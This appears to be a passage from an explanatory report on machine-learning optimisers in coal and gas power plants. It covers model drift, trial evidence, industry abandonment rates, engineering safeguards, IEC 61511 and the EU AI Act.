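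A program that learns from fixed records is prone to the optimizer's curse, because it may prefer actions that the records barely cover. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) calls this a key challenge of the approach. To guard against it, Zhan and colleagues discarded simulated results when tiny changes in the inputs made the prediction vary widely, and they lowered the score of combinations that were rare in the records. Neither defence detects wear that has happened since the records were made, so a setting that was common last year passes both tests even if the boiler now responds to it differently.

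Operators at four coal-fired stations received the program's advice on their screens. Zhan and colleagues report tests of one to two hours at two of the stations, in which efficiency peaked at 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points above its starting value. The peak is a poor measure because it selects favourable noise, as an optimiser does. If efficiency fluctuated around an unchanged average with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the highest of ten independent readings would on average be 0.31 points above that average. In some tests, the exhaust gas also became about 9 °C cooler and less unburned carbon remained in the ash, which makes a real improvement more likely. But the tests included no comparison periods with the old settings.

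Zhan and colleagues left out very old records because equipment changes and deteriorates, and they designed the system to be retrained every few months. Their tests lasted two hours at most, which is too short to show whether this retraining works.

### How many optimisers stay in use

EPRI's *Power Plant Optimization Industry Experience* (2005), a survey of the US industry, gives the best evidence on how many plants keep using optimisation software. It estimated that 280 to 300 US coal-fired units had installed the software and that only 100 to 130 of them, or 35 to 45 percent, still used it. The estimate is rough because it relied on 15 utilities with about 100 units.

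Outdated models were part of the reason. Some plants replaced heat exchangers, added NOx controls or changed their coal, and then had to recalibrate the optimiser. Several decided this would cost too much and switched it off. Other reasons were unrelated to the model, such as a supplier going out of business or the one engineer who looked after the system leaving. EPRI doesn't list slow wear as a separate reason, but operators who said the benefits didn't justify the cost may have been using models that had become inaccurate.

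All the surviving coal-plant systems worked automatically. About 65 installations of one product, Ultramax, only gave advice, and each stopped being useful when the engineers stopped consulting it. Automatic retraining didn't guarantee that a system would stay in use. GNOCIS Plus, a later version of GNOCIS, retrained itself as plant conditions changed, according to Modern Power Systems, but EPRI found only one of about 20 GNOCIS installations still running. EPRI advised utilities to set aside 10 to 20 percent of an engineer's time for the system after installation, and more after major changes to the plant.

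### Trials on gas turbines and other plant

Siemens Energy sells a system that responds directly to wear. As described earlier, fouling can cause the controller to run the engine too cool. The company's *GT Auto Tuner* describes a physical model that estimates the turbine inlet temperature from an energy balance, and a controller that raises this temperature back to its target. A separate program, trained by reinforcement learning on recorded data, adjusts the fuel distribution to limit NOx and pressure oscillations in the combustor.

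Five large turbines at Jebel Ali in Dubai were the first to use it. In Power Progress' *Utilizing reinforcement learning tools for real-time optimization of aging gas turbines*, a Siemens Energy executive reports up to 3.5 MW more power from each turbine and up to 10 percent less NOx. These are the best results rather than averages, and the article gives neither the length of the comparison nor the conditions before and after. The extra power is plausible, since restoring the intended temperature should recover some of the lost power. This adjustment mostly compensates for the wear and doesn't remove the dirt from the blades.

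The inlet temperature is too high to measure directly, so the controller would act on any error in the estimate. If the energy balance relies on a fuel meter that has drifted low, for example, the estimate will be too low and the controller will add fuel. The turbine will produce more power, which looks like a success, but its blades will run hotter than intended and wear faster. Control can also affect wear when the model is accurate. According to a 2017 report by the German science news service idw, lowering emissions typically shortens a turbine's life because of oscillations in the combustor.

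GE Vernova's software for smaller turbines adjusts the flame temperature and fuel distribution every two seconds. The company's sales page, *Gas Turbine Performance Software*, reports that NOx emissions fell by 10 percent at one customer plant and by up to 12 percent at another, and that neither plant has needed manual tuning since. The page includes no comparison turbine and does not report the model's error over time.

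*Operational Hybrid Neural Network Model for NO Forecast and Control* (Chu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) applies a neural network to a narrower task at a 1,000 MW coal-fired unit. The network predicts NOx and controls the injection of ammonia, which removes NOx from the flue gas. Such a task is easier to supervise because it has one main action, whose effect appears in the measured emissions.

Trials elsewhere show that frequent measurements also help when a model guides the controls. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes a controller for the acidity of algae tanks that learned from an ordinary controller's records and then updated itself daily. A controller that learns only from old records has more trouble handling changes in the machine. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026) reports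 a brief trial on a fusion machine and notes that such methods usually assume the machine's behaviour stays fixed. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) draws on a deployment in a research factory and predicts further obstacles in ordinary production.

### Safeguards

A plant can start by running the model in advisory mode and comparing its recommendations with what the operators do. Since advice-only systems tend to fall out of use, this trial should have an end date. The plant can then let the software change a few settings, switching it on or off at random for periods of, for example, a day. The periods with and without it then cover similar weather, fuel and fouling, which makes the comparison much fairer than a single before-and-after test. A new version of the model should pass the same kind of promotion test as any other replacement.

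Hard limits should apply to both the settings and how fast they can change. *HOFLON* (2025) builds both ideas into the optimiser by keeping actions close to those in past data and penalising rapid changes. These limits still depend on a learned description of the past, so the control system should enforce its own. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes building-cooling trials in which a local control system checked the software's actions before applying them. Energy savings were about 9 percent at one site and 13 percent at another.

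The limits should use measured quantities where possible. A limit on NOx offers little protection if the NOx figure comes from the model that the optimiser is exploiting.

The system that shuts the turbine down in an emergency must work independently of the model, with its own sensors for the most dangerous conditions. GE Vernova says its software can't harm the turbine because the control system's safety programming always takes precedence. Giving the safety programming precedence is good design, but the claim is too strong. Safety limits can prevent an overspeed or a flame failure, but running slightly too hot for thousands of hours can damage the blades without crossing any limit.

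Operators also need a quick way back to the old controller. Operators at Baldwin had a master switch for the optimiser and could also disable individual adjustments to fuel and air. The system should switch back automatically if an important sensor fails or an input leaves the operating envelope. The old controller's settings can become outdated too, so engineers should test after an overhaul whether they are still safe.

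### Safety standards and the EU AI Act

IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants, treats ordinary control and safety functions as separate layers of protection. An optimiser that only adjusts set points belongs to ordinary control. A learned model that decides when to cut off the fuel would have to meet much stricter requirements. Engineers would have to assess the effect on safety before each change to the model, so weekly retraining would be very hard to justify.

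The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. Requirements for these systems include risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and suitable accuracy. Developers of systems that keep learning in service must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed into later inputs, a problem similar to the oxygen example above. An optimiser backed by an independent protection system may fall outside the high-risk category, depending on whether the optimiser's failure could endanger people or property.

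The Act originally set these obligations to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for this group, so operators should check which date applies to their system.

### Accidents and unreported failures

*Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains* (Brintrup, Baryannis and colleagues, 2023) lists failure to retrain a model among the risky practices in manufacturing, because it can lead to wrong conclusions. This is a general warning, not an account of a particular accident.

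Even a complete lack of published accidents would be weak evidence that outdated models are safe. Independent protection systems should stop most dangerous errors before they cause damage, and the remaining errors mainly waste fuel, raise emissions or shorten blade life. If a blade cracks after two years at slightly too high a temperature, investigators may record the cause as overheating without asking whether a model had set the temperature. Plants also have little reason to publicise such failures. Many of the utilities in EPRI's survey wanted to keep their names and experience confidential, and a plant that distrusts its optimiser can simply switch it off.

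Investigators could find such cases more easily if plants recorded which model version was active, when engineers last checked it against a measurement, and which settings it had changed. They could then compare the model's predictions with the machine's behaviour before the failure and see whether the error had been growing since the last overhaul.
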